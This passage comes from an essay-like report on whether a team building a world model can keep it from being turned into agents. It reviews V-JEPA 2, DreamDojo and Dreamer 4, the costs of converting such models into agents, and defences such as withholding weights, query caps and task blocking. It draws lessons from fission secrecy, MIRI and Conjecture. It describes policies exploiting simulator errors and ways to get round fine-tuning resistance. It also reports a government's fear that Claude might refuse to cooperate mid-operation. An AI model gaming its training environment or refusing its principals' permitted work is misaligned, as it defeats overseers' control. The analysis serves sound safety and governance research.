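The second route needs no policy. A planner proposes several sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the result of each, picks the best, carries out its first action, observes the real result and starts again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. In the heated room, at 18 degrees with a goal of 20, a planner that looks two steps ahead compares four sequences. "On, on" leads to 19 and then 20 degrees, "on, off" to 19 and 18, "off, on" to 17 and 18, and "off, off" to 17 and 16. The planner chooses "on, on", switches the heater on for ten minutes and reads the thermometer. A robot arm has too many possible sequences to list, so its planner has to try a sample.

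In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this method with the Meta model mentioned earlier, the one with 62 hours of robot data. They first trained a network of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video without any recorded actions. The training program hides patches of a clip, and the network predicts a learned summary of what is missing. Because it doesn't have to predict exact pixels, it can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

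The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one on top of it, with 300 million parameters, to predict how the summary changes when a robot arm moves. They used under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, an existing collection of robot data. The planner receives a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place, and searches for movements that lead there. In two laboratories that had contributed no data, the robot arms grasped and moved unfamiliar objects without any reward or task-specific training. The tasks were simple, and people still had to supply the pictures, including those of intermediate steps.

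In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) sort video world models by whether they predict passively, take actions as input, or interact in a closed loop. Meta trained a passive predictor on the million hours of video, then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to make it take actions as input. A team that builds only a passive model therefore can't rely on it being useless for agents, because someone else could adapt it with a similar amount of data.

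### DreamDojo: human video first, one robot later

Nvidia's *DreamDojo* goes further in learning from people. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday things with their hands. Nearly all of it lacked any record of the movements, so they used a separate 700-million-parameter network to infer them.

This network takes two successive frames and compresses the difference between them into 32 numbers. A second part reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Since 32 numbers can't hold a picture, they end up describing what moved. Gao and colleagues call them *latent actions*, and similar movements by a human hand and a robot gripper get similar numbers. DreamDojo then learns to predict video from frames and latent actions.

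To adapt the model to a particular robot, the engineers replace the layer that takes in actions and continue training the whole network on a fairly small set of recordings from that robot. The adapted model can still handle objects and rooms that don't appear in the robot data.

Gao and colleagues then used DreamDojo to plan. Five versions of a fruit-packing policy each generated a possible movement, DreamDojo predicted the outcomes, and a separate network estimated which outcome was closest to completing the current step. Over ten scenes, a small sample, this raised the success rate by 17 per cent compared with the best single version and nearly doubled it compared with picking a movement at random. The policies did not need retraining. A compressed version of DreamDojo runs at almost 11 frames per second on one data-centre processor, and the researchers also steered a virtual robot in real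 time on a desktop computer with a high-end gaming card.

Nvidia has made DreamDojo's weights, its code and the data for adapting the model to a robot openly available, according to the company's director of AI, Jim Fan, as reported in The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*.

### How the costs compare

| System | Data for the predictor | Extra data for control | What the extra training changes |
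|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of play | Task and reward labels for the same recordings | The whole network in phase two, then only small heads |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours of robot recordings | A new network of 300 million parameters |
| DreamDojo | 44,711 hours of human video | A small set of recordings from one robot | The whole network |

Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p processors, but they do not say how much of that computing went into each phase. DreamDojo allows a better estimate. Its main training ran for 140,000 steps of 1,024 clips each, about 143 million clips, on 256 Nvidia H100 processors. Adapting it to a robot took 50,000 steps of 512 clips each, about 26 million clips of the same length, on half as many processors. By that count, the adaptation took less than a fifth as much computing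 as the main training. The true share is smaller, because DreamDojo started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a large video model that Nvidia had already trained.

That figure covers fitting the simulator to one robot. Training a policy inside it costs extra, mostly for running the simulator. Dreamer 4's model generates 21 frames per second on a single H100, or about 1.8 million frames a day, equal to 25 hours of play. Anyone who has the weights can rent more processors. Each additional agent adds only the cost of running the simulator.

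By the head-start test, then, a team that finishes its world model has already paid for the most expensive part of building an agent, and anyone who later obtains the weights avoids that expense.

### Where the conversion fails

A policy trained in a simulator learns whatever earns reward there, including ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the recorded room never fell below 10 degrees, so the learned simulator has no data for colder rooms and happens to predict 25 degrees after any reading below 10. The policy is rewarded for temperatures above 20, and a run starts at 11 degrees. Earning the first reward takes ten steps with the heater on, but with it off the simulated room cools to 10, then to 9, and then jumps to 25. The policy therefore learns to leave the heater off, which makes the real room colder.

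Developers have found ways to limit this. In Dreamer 4, the KL term keeps the policy near human behaviour, where the recordings are dense. The second phase also trains the forecasts only on a representative sample of the recordings, because a model trained on too many successful runs predicts success too often. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for seven simple video games inside a frozen world model. It varied the length of the imagined runs at random so that the agents could not learn tricks that work only when every run ends at the same step. The agents did well on levels they had never seen.

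In 20 fruit-packing scenes, success rates inside DreamDojo ranked policies almost exactly as real trials did, with a correlation of 0.995. But Gao and colleagues report that the simulated rates are often higher than the real ones because the model is poor at generating subtle failures. It also handles rare movements badly, such as slapping or fast waving. Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors and the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's persistent problems.

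How much can a given error cost? Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a limit on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality:

|J(real) − J(model)| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + C · ε_dyn, with C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors that the learned reward and the learned dynamics make on a single step. L_f, L_r and L_π measure how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change a little. Take γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1. An error of 0.01 in the reward can then shift the return by at most 0.1, and an error of 0.01 in the dynamics by at most about 0.42. Mistakes about what happens next can do more damage in this example because each one also spoils the starting point for the following step.

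The result holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which roughly means that small differences shrink from step to step. Even the heated room fails this condition, because a thermostat jumps from "on" to "off" at 20 degrees. In tests on 525 artificial problems that met the conditions, at least within a limited range, the limit always held, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap. A team that hopes to publish a deliberately blurred model can't use this formula to show that the model is useless for agents, because the formula gives the most damage that errors could do, and they usually do much less.

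The best evidence that conversion still fails in practice comes from predictions of objects. For *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (October 2026), Dong, Bagchi and colleagues trained versions of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 on between 300 and 30,000 hours of first-person video. They measured how well the predicted outlines of hands and handled objects overlapped with the real ones. Because the measurement is imperfect, a perfect forecast would score about 0.9. When the model received a drawn skeleton of the person's arms and hands, its score was heading towards a ceiling of 0.80 for hands but only 0.565 for objects. In one example, the hands were almost exactly right, but the sheet of paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout.

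Quadrupling the model's size raised the ceiling for objects by 0.034. At that rate, closing the gap would take about six more quadruplings, or some 4,000 times as many parameters. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because a single frame doesn't reveal an object's weight or friction, and because the hand hides the point of contact. Changing the training method helped a little, and they conclude that further progress depends on the training method as well as the amount of data. The test had only 150 clips, all recorded in the same style, but it measured what an agent that handles objects most needs from a simulator.

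This weakness currently slows anyone trying to train such agents from video alone, but a model good enough for Ruthenis's safety work would not have it.

Minecraft has two other worlds besides its ordinary one, with different landscapes and materials. Hafner and colleagues found that a model trained only on the ordinary world generated the other two poorly. When they added video of those worlds without any actions, the model responded to actions there about three-quarters as well as one trained with all the action labels. Keeping a subject out of the recordings therefore limits what an agent can practise, but removing only the action labels has little effect. This supports leaving agents out of the training data, at least as protection against theft of the weights.

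### What a developer could deny

Action labels are the least effective thing to withhold. Meta needed only a few dozen hours of robot recordings, and Nvidia inferred the actions from the video itself. On one of DreamDojo's tests, pretraining with latent actions brought 88 per cent of the improvement that came from using actions measured with special gloves, though both improvements were small. If a model already takes actions as input, as any simulator does, an outsider needs labels only to fit it to a new body.

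Withholding rewards is hardly a better safeguard. V-JEPA 2 plans towards a picture of the goal, and Dreamer 4's reward head learned from events that the recordings already listed. An outsider's rewards don't have to be accurate either. Timor and colleagues show that random errors that average out to zero leave the direction of learning unchanged on average. They only make learning noisier, and more imagined runs reduce the noise. Someone who can't score runs carefully can therefore often score them roughly and use more computing, but errors that always lean the same way mislead the policy however many runs it gets.

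Withholding the weights does more, because it denies outsiders everything the network has learned internally. In Minecraft, that learning accounted for much of the rise from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent. Withholding the weights also lets the developer monitor use and cut it off. An outsider with an account can still collect the model's predictions and use them to train a policy or an imitation of the model. The compressed version of DreamDojo learned partly from 10,000 examples of the full model's output, although it also started from the full model's weights, which an outsider would not have.

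A developer who sells access can also refuse to let customers fine-tune the model. Customers could then use only the robot bodies and controls it already supports, since DreamDojo needed further training of all its weights for each new robot. But the developer also has to avoid returning the model's internal summaries, because customers could train a new network on them. Meta's researchers did this with the output of their own large network, which they left frozen.

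Finally, the team could limit the number of queries. A cap slows a planner for as long as it operates but slows a policy only during training, although training takes a great many queries. Hafner and colleagues do not say how many imagined steps Dreamer 4 took, so it is hard to know where to set a cap. The section on Genie 3 contains a calculation of how much a limit on access slows training. A cap also hinders any safety work by outside researchers, since they query the same service.

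### Building the resistance into the model

The measures above protect a model only while its weights stay private. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposes a defence called *task blocking* that could still work after the weights are published. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an adversary who fine-tunes the model for a harmful task, and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning makes little progress while the model stays good at its intended task. In a small demonstration, a language model could still be trained to identify people's professions from short biographies but was harder to train to identify their gender. The aim is to increase the computing power, data and skill that misuse requires. *Self-Destructing Models* presents task blocking as a supplement to access controls, and notes that no single strategy prevents harmful use.

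Such resistance tends to weaken with time. The developer has to choose in advance which adversaries to simulate, but someone who holds the weights can try other methods as often as they like, on computers that get cheaper every year. The developer also can't fix a copy that someone else already has. A delay of a few months could still matter if it made the head start longer than the safety work takes.

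Task blocking is also harder to apply to a world model, because it works best when the harmful task differs from the useful one, as identifying gender differs from identifying profession. A team that wants to predict the result of an action uses the model in the same way as someone training a policy, so blocking the training would also block the prediction. Training a policy also doesn't require changing the world model. Güzel and colleagues' agents were separate networks that learned from the pictures a frozen model produced, with rewards from another separate network. A world model that resisted every attempt at fine-tuning would still return the next frame for any action, and training those agents required little more than that from the world model.

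## Nuclear fission, 1939–1945: a small group withholds its measurements

A team that can't make its world model useless for training agents has to keep the model and the ideas behind it secret. A few physicists tried something similar in 1939 and 1940, at first without government support, to keep results on uranium from Nazi Germany.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, releases new neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a *chain reaction*. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. If k is 0.995, 1,000 neutrons become 995, then 990, and the reaction eventually stops, while if k is 1.005, the number doubles every 139 generations.

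### The campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His British colleagues found secrecy in science alien, and they thought his idea for a chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time.

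News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while he took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris. He warned that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons, and said he would cable if the physicists in New York decided on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The Paris group assumed that Szilard had given up, and in mid-March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

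The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, a day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. Even after the Paris note, nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

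The plan nearly worked. Leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Authors would still submit papers to journals, which would record the date they were received but not print them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts.

Joliot-Curie's group refused in early April to withhold its measurements. It believed in open science and thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If someone else published first, the group might lose credit and research funding. It found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. It also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken American press release had led it to think that the main facts were already public. *Atomic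 Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account written by the physicist Henry Smyth in 1945, mentions only an early letter in the *Physical Review* and omits most of the group's reasons.

On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both governments began supporting research. The Paris group's judgement about bombs was reasonable for the design physicists then imagined, which needed tons of natural uranium. Within about a year, others worked out two far more practical designs.

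### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists for papers they did not publish. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral replied that the scientists could censor themselves if they wanted to.

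Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard's reply implied that an official secrecy scheme was under way, which was hardly true, and Turner asked the journal to delay his paper.

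But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had carried out the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection to fission. People can't withhold a dangerous result if they don't recognise the danger. Ruthenis's rule about sensitive ideas has the same gap, because the person best placed to see the danger may not have heard the idea.

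Protests over the letter helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to set up a censorship committee within the National Research Council. (Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, Weart to around the beginning of June.) Journal editors sent Breit their fission papers, and his committee reviewed them by post. It cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. When the sensitive papers could be published, their authors were to get the original date and an acknowledgement. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research. As German troops pursued what was left of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the system six months earlier.

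Breit's scheme protected scientists' credit for their work, and Ruthenis's plan for privacy does not mention credit. A small team could easily add that protection, but it could not copy the editors' role, because AI researchers can post papers online without asking an editor.

### The graphite measurement

The most important measurement the physicists withheld concerned graphite. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare kind of uranium that sustains the reaction. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

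Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area of one nucleus. They measure it in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) or millibarns. To find it for graphite, they let neutrons spread through a large block, measured how far the neutrons typically got before something absorbed them, and calculated

σₐ = 1/(3N²σₛL²).

σₐ is the absorption cross section, N the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ the cross section for bouncing off an atom, and L the measured distance. The farther the neutrons get, the less the graphite absorbs.

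In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section as 3.0 millibarns, which made a graphite reactor look possible. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested Germany's best industrial graphite, made by Siemens, and measured a neutron absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns. To separate the carbon's contribution from that of its impurities, they burned a sample and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7. That left 7.5 for the carbon, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction required less than 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work unless the uranium was enriched, and the German programme turned to heavy water.

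The subtraction went wrong because the boron in graphite absorbs neutrons very strongly, and some of it escapes as vapour when the graphite burns. Fermi had burned graphite two weeks earlier and been just as puzzled by how little the ash absorbed. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle measured boron in the Siemens graphite a few months after Bothe's test.

Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war by leading the Germans back to graphite. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, also calls Bothe's measurement mistaken. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that the materials mattered much more than the mistake. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data. Both sides had used a value for the scattering cross-section,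 σₛ, that was about a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high.

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| DCC, probably Fermi's graphite of 1940 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer, American, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
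| Pure carbon | Bothe 7.5; Fermi 3.0, later 4.9 | 3.2 | 0 |

Even after correction, the Siemens graphite absorbed nearly twice as much as the graphite in the first American reactor. Stronger heating drives off most other impurities but not boron, so the raw material has to be low in boron. In the winter of 1941–42, the Americans found a low-boron petroleum coke from the Kendall oil company in Pennsylvania. A test pile with graphite made from it reached a k of 0.995 in May 1942. Siemens had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and German steelmakers were short of coke of every kind. A review from February 1942 shows that the German army knew about the boron but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was rational.

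Their case is stronger, though it allows that secrecy had some effect. If the value of 3.0 had been published, Bothe would have learned that his figure for carbon was too high and that he should look for impurities. Hanle worked that out anyway, so the Germans lost perhaps a year or two of better-directed effort, and publication could not have given them Kendall's coke. The withheld number was also partly luck. Park and colleagues think it almost certainly came from errors in Fermi's set-up, and a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

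Secrecy also had drawbacks. French physicists who escaped to England preferred heavy water, and the British followed them, so withholding Fermi's value misled allies too. The German army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly. A team that divides its knowledge among members to limit leaks may similarly keep a correction from the person who needs it.

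### What secrecy did not prevent

Suppliers could guess what the graphite was for, because nobody in America had ever ordered so much pure graphite. The manufacturer National Carbon employed a physicist, Herbert MacPherson, who knew that boron absorbs neutrons, and his colleagues speculated about the purpose of the orders.

Rivals could also learn from the silence. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, describes the paper as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. By the usual account, in 1942 Flerov searched Western journals for responses, found none, noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing, and warned Stalin that the Americans were working on a bomb. Soviet spies had also given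 warning the year before, when they reported on British research. Still, a researcher who publishes regularly and then stops shows attentive rivals where to look. Ruthenis reduces this risk by continuing to post about his goals and his theory.

Espionage did the most damage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. His spying, the subject of Williams's *The Fuchs Case*, came to light only in 1949. In August of that year, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Fuchs understood the danger, contributed a great deal and was discreet with everyone except his Soviet contacts. He disagreed about who should have the bomb, but a team that selects for understanding and usefulness would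 probably still have hired him.

### How the physicists lost control

Szilard's group prepared to hide its results from rivals, but not to govern their use at home. Its pact covered publication and included no ownership, contract or vote that would give the physicists a say in what their own side did.

They also brought in the government themselves. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that in 1939 Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt, warning of German research and urging an American effort. Szilard feared that Germany would get a bomb first, and universities could not pay for a reactor. Columbia received a $40,000 government contract, which paid Szilard's salary from November 1940.

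State support helped the physicists get materials quickly. In 1942 they needed 250 tons of very pure graphite by the end of the year. The War Production Board took over National Carbon's capacity within a week, and the company's liaison told a physicist that his instructions were to "do what you tell me to do and shut up". But the Army took over the whole project that same year, before the first reactor ran on 2 December, so H_state was zero by the head-start test.

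Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many of the scientists had joined. At the Chicago laboratory, Szilard and James Franck were prominent among those who told policy makers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and who wanted international control, according to the CERN Courier. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. The petition went through Army channels, and as far as historians can tell Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Szilard had earlier campaigned for secrecy, but when he tried to publish the petition later that month, the Army classified it as secret, which kept him from appealing to the public.

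The government released Smyth's report within a week of Hiroshima. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, relates that physicists who wrote a book on fission soon afterwards said any colleague could work out the book's contents from that report and the recent literature. Officials thus decided both how to use the bomb and what to reveal about it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

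Most of the differences between a bomb and a world model make the team's task harder. Someone who learned Fermi's number still needed hundreds of tons of graphite, purified uranium and, for a bomb, plants that employed tens of thousands of people, whereas someone who copies a world model's weights needs only rented processors. The war also helped the physicists persuade doubters like Lawrence, while a peacetime team would have to ask for the same sacrifice from people who may see no emergency.

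The team may find secrecy easier than Szilard did, because its compression algorithm would be new. Hahn and Strassmann had published the central discovery before Szilard tried to keep fission research secret, and any good laboratory could repeat the measurements he wanted to hide. If Ruthenis is right that almost nobody is looking for a new compression algorithm, others might not discover the team's for years.

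The two groups also had different goals. Szilard wanted his own side to have the weapon before Hitler did, and did not object to its use until 1945. Ruthenis doesn't want anyone, including his own side, to build the agent, so a government would defeat his purpose as soon as it took over his model to train agents.

### The Department of Defense and Anthropic, 2026

A recent dispute tested what a company can do when a government wants fewer limits on a model. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, used Anthropic's language model Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce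 them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In late 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

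Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, and that the law required no hostile intent by the supplier. The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials have asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the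 Pentagon can punish them for it. Morse thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026).

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the government as a customer, including an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government could use other suppliers, and Hegseth told the company that its competitors had never raised such concerns. A small team with the only powerful world model would be in a weaker position, because a government that wanted one would have no other supplier and therefore more reason to compel the team.

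## MIRI: research kept private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making advanced AI safe. In *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI had only its own staff to enforce this policy, whereas the American physicists of 1940 had help from journal editors and later the Army in enforcing their silence.

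The policy covered, among other things, a set of projects that MIRI had begun in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. The resulting network is hard for people to read. MIRI wanted to build AI on a different foundation that was just as widely applicable but transparent from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. Ruthenis has a similar aim, so MIRI's policy is a natural precedent for his plan to share sensitive ideas only with trusted people.

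### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI worried that its insights might help others build powerful AI sooner, but it could not tell which ones would. Soares thought a theory of safe AI could resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 comes out as between 2 and 3. This keeps track of errors but makes no calculation faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery of that kind. Probability theory alone cannot sort photographs of cats, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares also thought the consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

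Most of his other reasons were about speed. He compared MIRI's early ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed their contents into a few equations. He thought writing up half-formed ideas for outsiders would take time and help hardly anyone.

Secrecy also made the researchers less inhibited. Many of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose possible misuse they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nobody would repeat what they heard. The new policy let them tell a colleague about an idea first and consider publication later. This benefit is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the researchers' own impressions. Sharing ideas this way also creates a risk for a team with a dangerous secret, because more people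 learn each idea before anyone has judged how dangerous it is.

### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares expected MIRI to find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, raise money, and get useful criticism from visitors and scientists elsewhere. Outside researchers would lose the benefit of its results, and secrecy would cause social difficulties and extra administration. He said these drawbacks were substantial. He promised to work on hiring, was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, and expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks in full. MIRI could still choose to share a result with, for example, the general public or another closed safety group.

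Hiring went fairly well. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to add about ten researchers in two years. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. By that December, eight had joined and a ninth was about to start.

MIRI did not run out of money either. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in support that year and slightly more than $7.4 million in spending. But $4.38 million of the support came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. A group that shows little of its work can operate this way as long as a rich donor trusts it, but it could lose most of its income if that donor changed its mind.

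### Three years of private work

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 projects but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI later turned mainly to policy and public communication.

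Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, taken on too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. Secrecy may have hurt the project, since an outside critic might have found a flaw sooner, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the ideas. MIRI did publish other work in 2020, including a mathematical account of how to divide a situation into an agent and its environment, but warned that its public research was not representative of all its research.

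Keeping failures secret also hurts other researchers. Ruthenis, who also wants a transparent alternative to opaque networks, cannot look up which approaches MIRI tried or where they failed. If he is pursuing one of them, he may spend a year rediscovering a failure that a few people at MIRI already know about.

As far as outsiders can tell, MIRI kept its research secret, which is somewhat encouraging for a world-model team. But hardly anyone was trying to get it. Soares guessed in 2018 that most people outside MIRI would see no practical use in the research, and he wrote that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. Rivals had little reason to bribe an employee, and an employee who left could not easily have turned the ideas into a product. MIRI also never had to decide what to do with a success. A finished world model that could train agents, by contrast, would give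 outsiders a reason to steal it and insiders a reason to sell it.

MIRI also had less to lose if others rediscovered what it had learned. It planned to release its understanding eventually, so Soares considered independent discovery mainly a waste of effort. A team that wants to keep everyone else from training agents would lose its head start if others made the same discovery.

### Conjecture's written rules

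Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, put its rules in writing. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, the company grew out of EleutherAI, an online community that built and published large language models, so its founders were used to releasing their work publicly. EleutherAI also assembled the Pile, the text collection that Ruthenis mentions as possible training data.

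Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies to information that could speed up the arrival of general AI, and sorts projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves down a row |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the list, and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
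| Public | Anyone | Nobody, since this is the last level |

Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the default was to agree. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to every secret and private project and could veto new names on a list. Staff were to discuss sensitive matters aloud rather than in writing. A deliberate leak meant immediate dismissal, even for senior managers. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, but Alfour would decide if Leahy was the suspect.

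The policy covers indirect clues. Conjecture treated even its interest in a published technique as sensitive, because outsiders might infer that the technique was worth pursuing. But if someone asked directly, staff were to admit that a policy prevented them from answering. This reveals a little, though probably less than a lie that someone later discovers.

Conjecture designed these rules to guard against accidents and left espionage to later policies. The rules also did not cover conversion by the organisation itself. All the examples of hazardous information involved outsiders learning something, and the penalties were for disclosure, so the policy did not restrict Conjecture's use of secret techniques in its own products. The man who guarded the secrets also ran the company. He may have been trustworthy, but a team worried that its leaders might change their minds would want someone else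 to hold the veto.

The company did gain commercial reasons to build capable systems. The undated *Our Story* describes a business that makes its own language models and builds on them for customers. Its approach, Cognitive Emulation, aims to produce systems people can audit and control, so selling them was consistent with the company's purpose. But if staff came across a hazardous way to train networks faster, they would now have a use for it in their work.

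Conjecture reported that many others supported the policy in conversation but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. If a company closes, it can no longer threaten to dismiss anyone, and a nondisclosure agreement has little force unless someone remains to enforce it. The remaining penalty is a ruined reputation in a small field, which Conjecture said was what trust between organisations mostly relied on. Leahy led Conjecture for four years. Ruthenis's group might have to keep its secret for longer than that, because he hoped to finish his model in three to five years and the secret would also have to last through the safety work.

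### The unilateralist's curse

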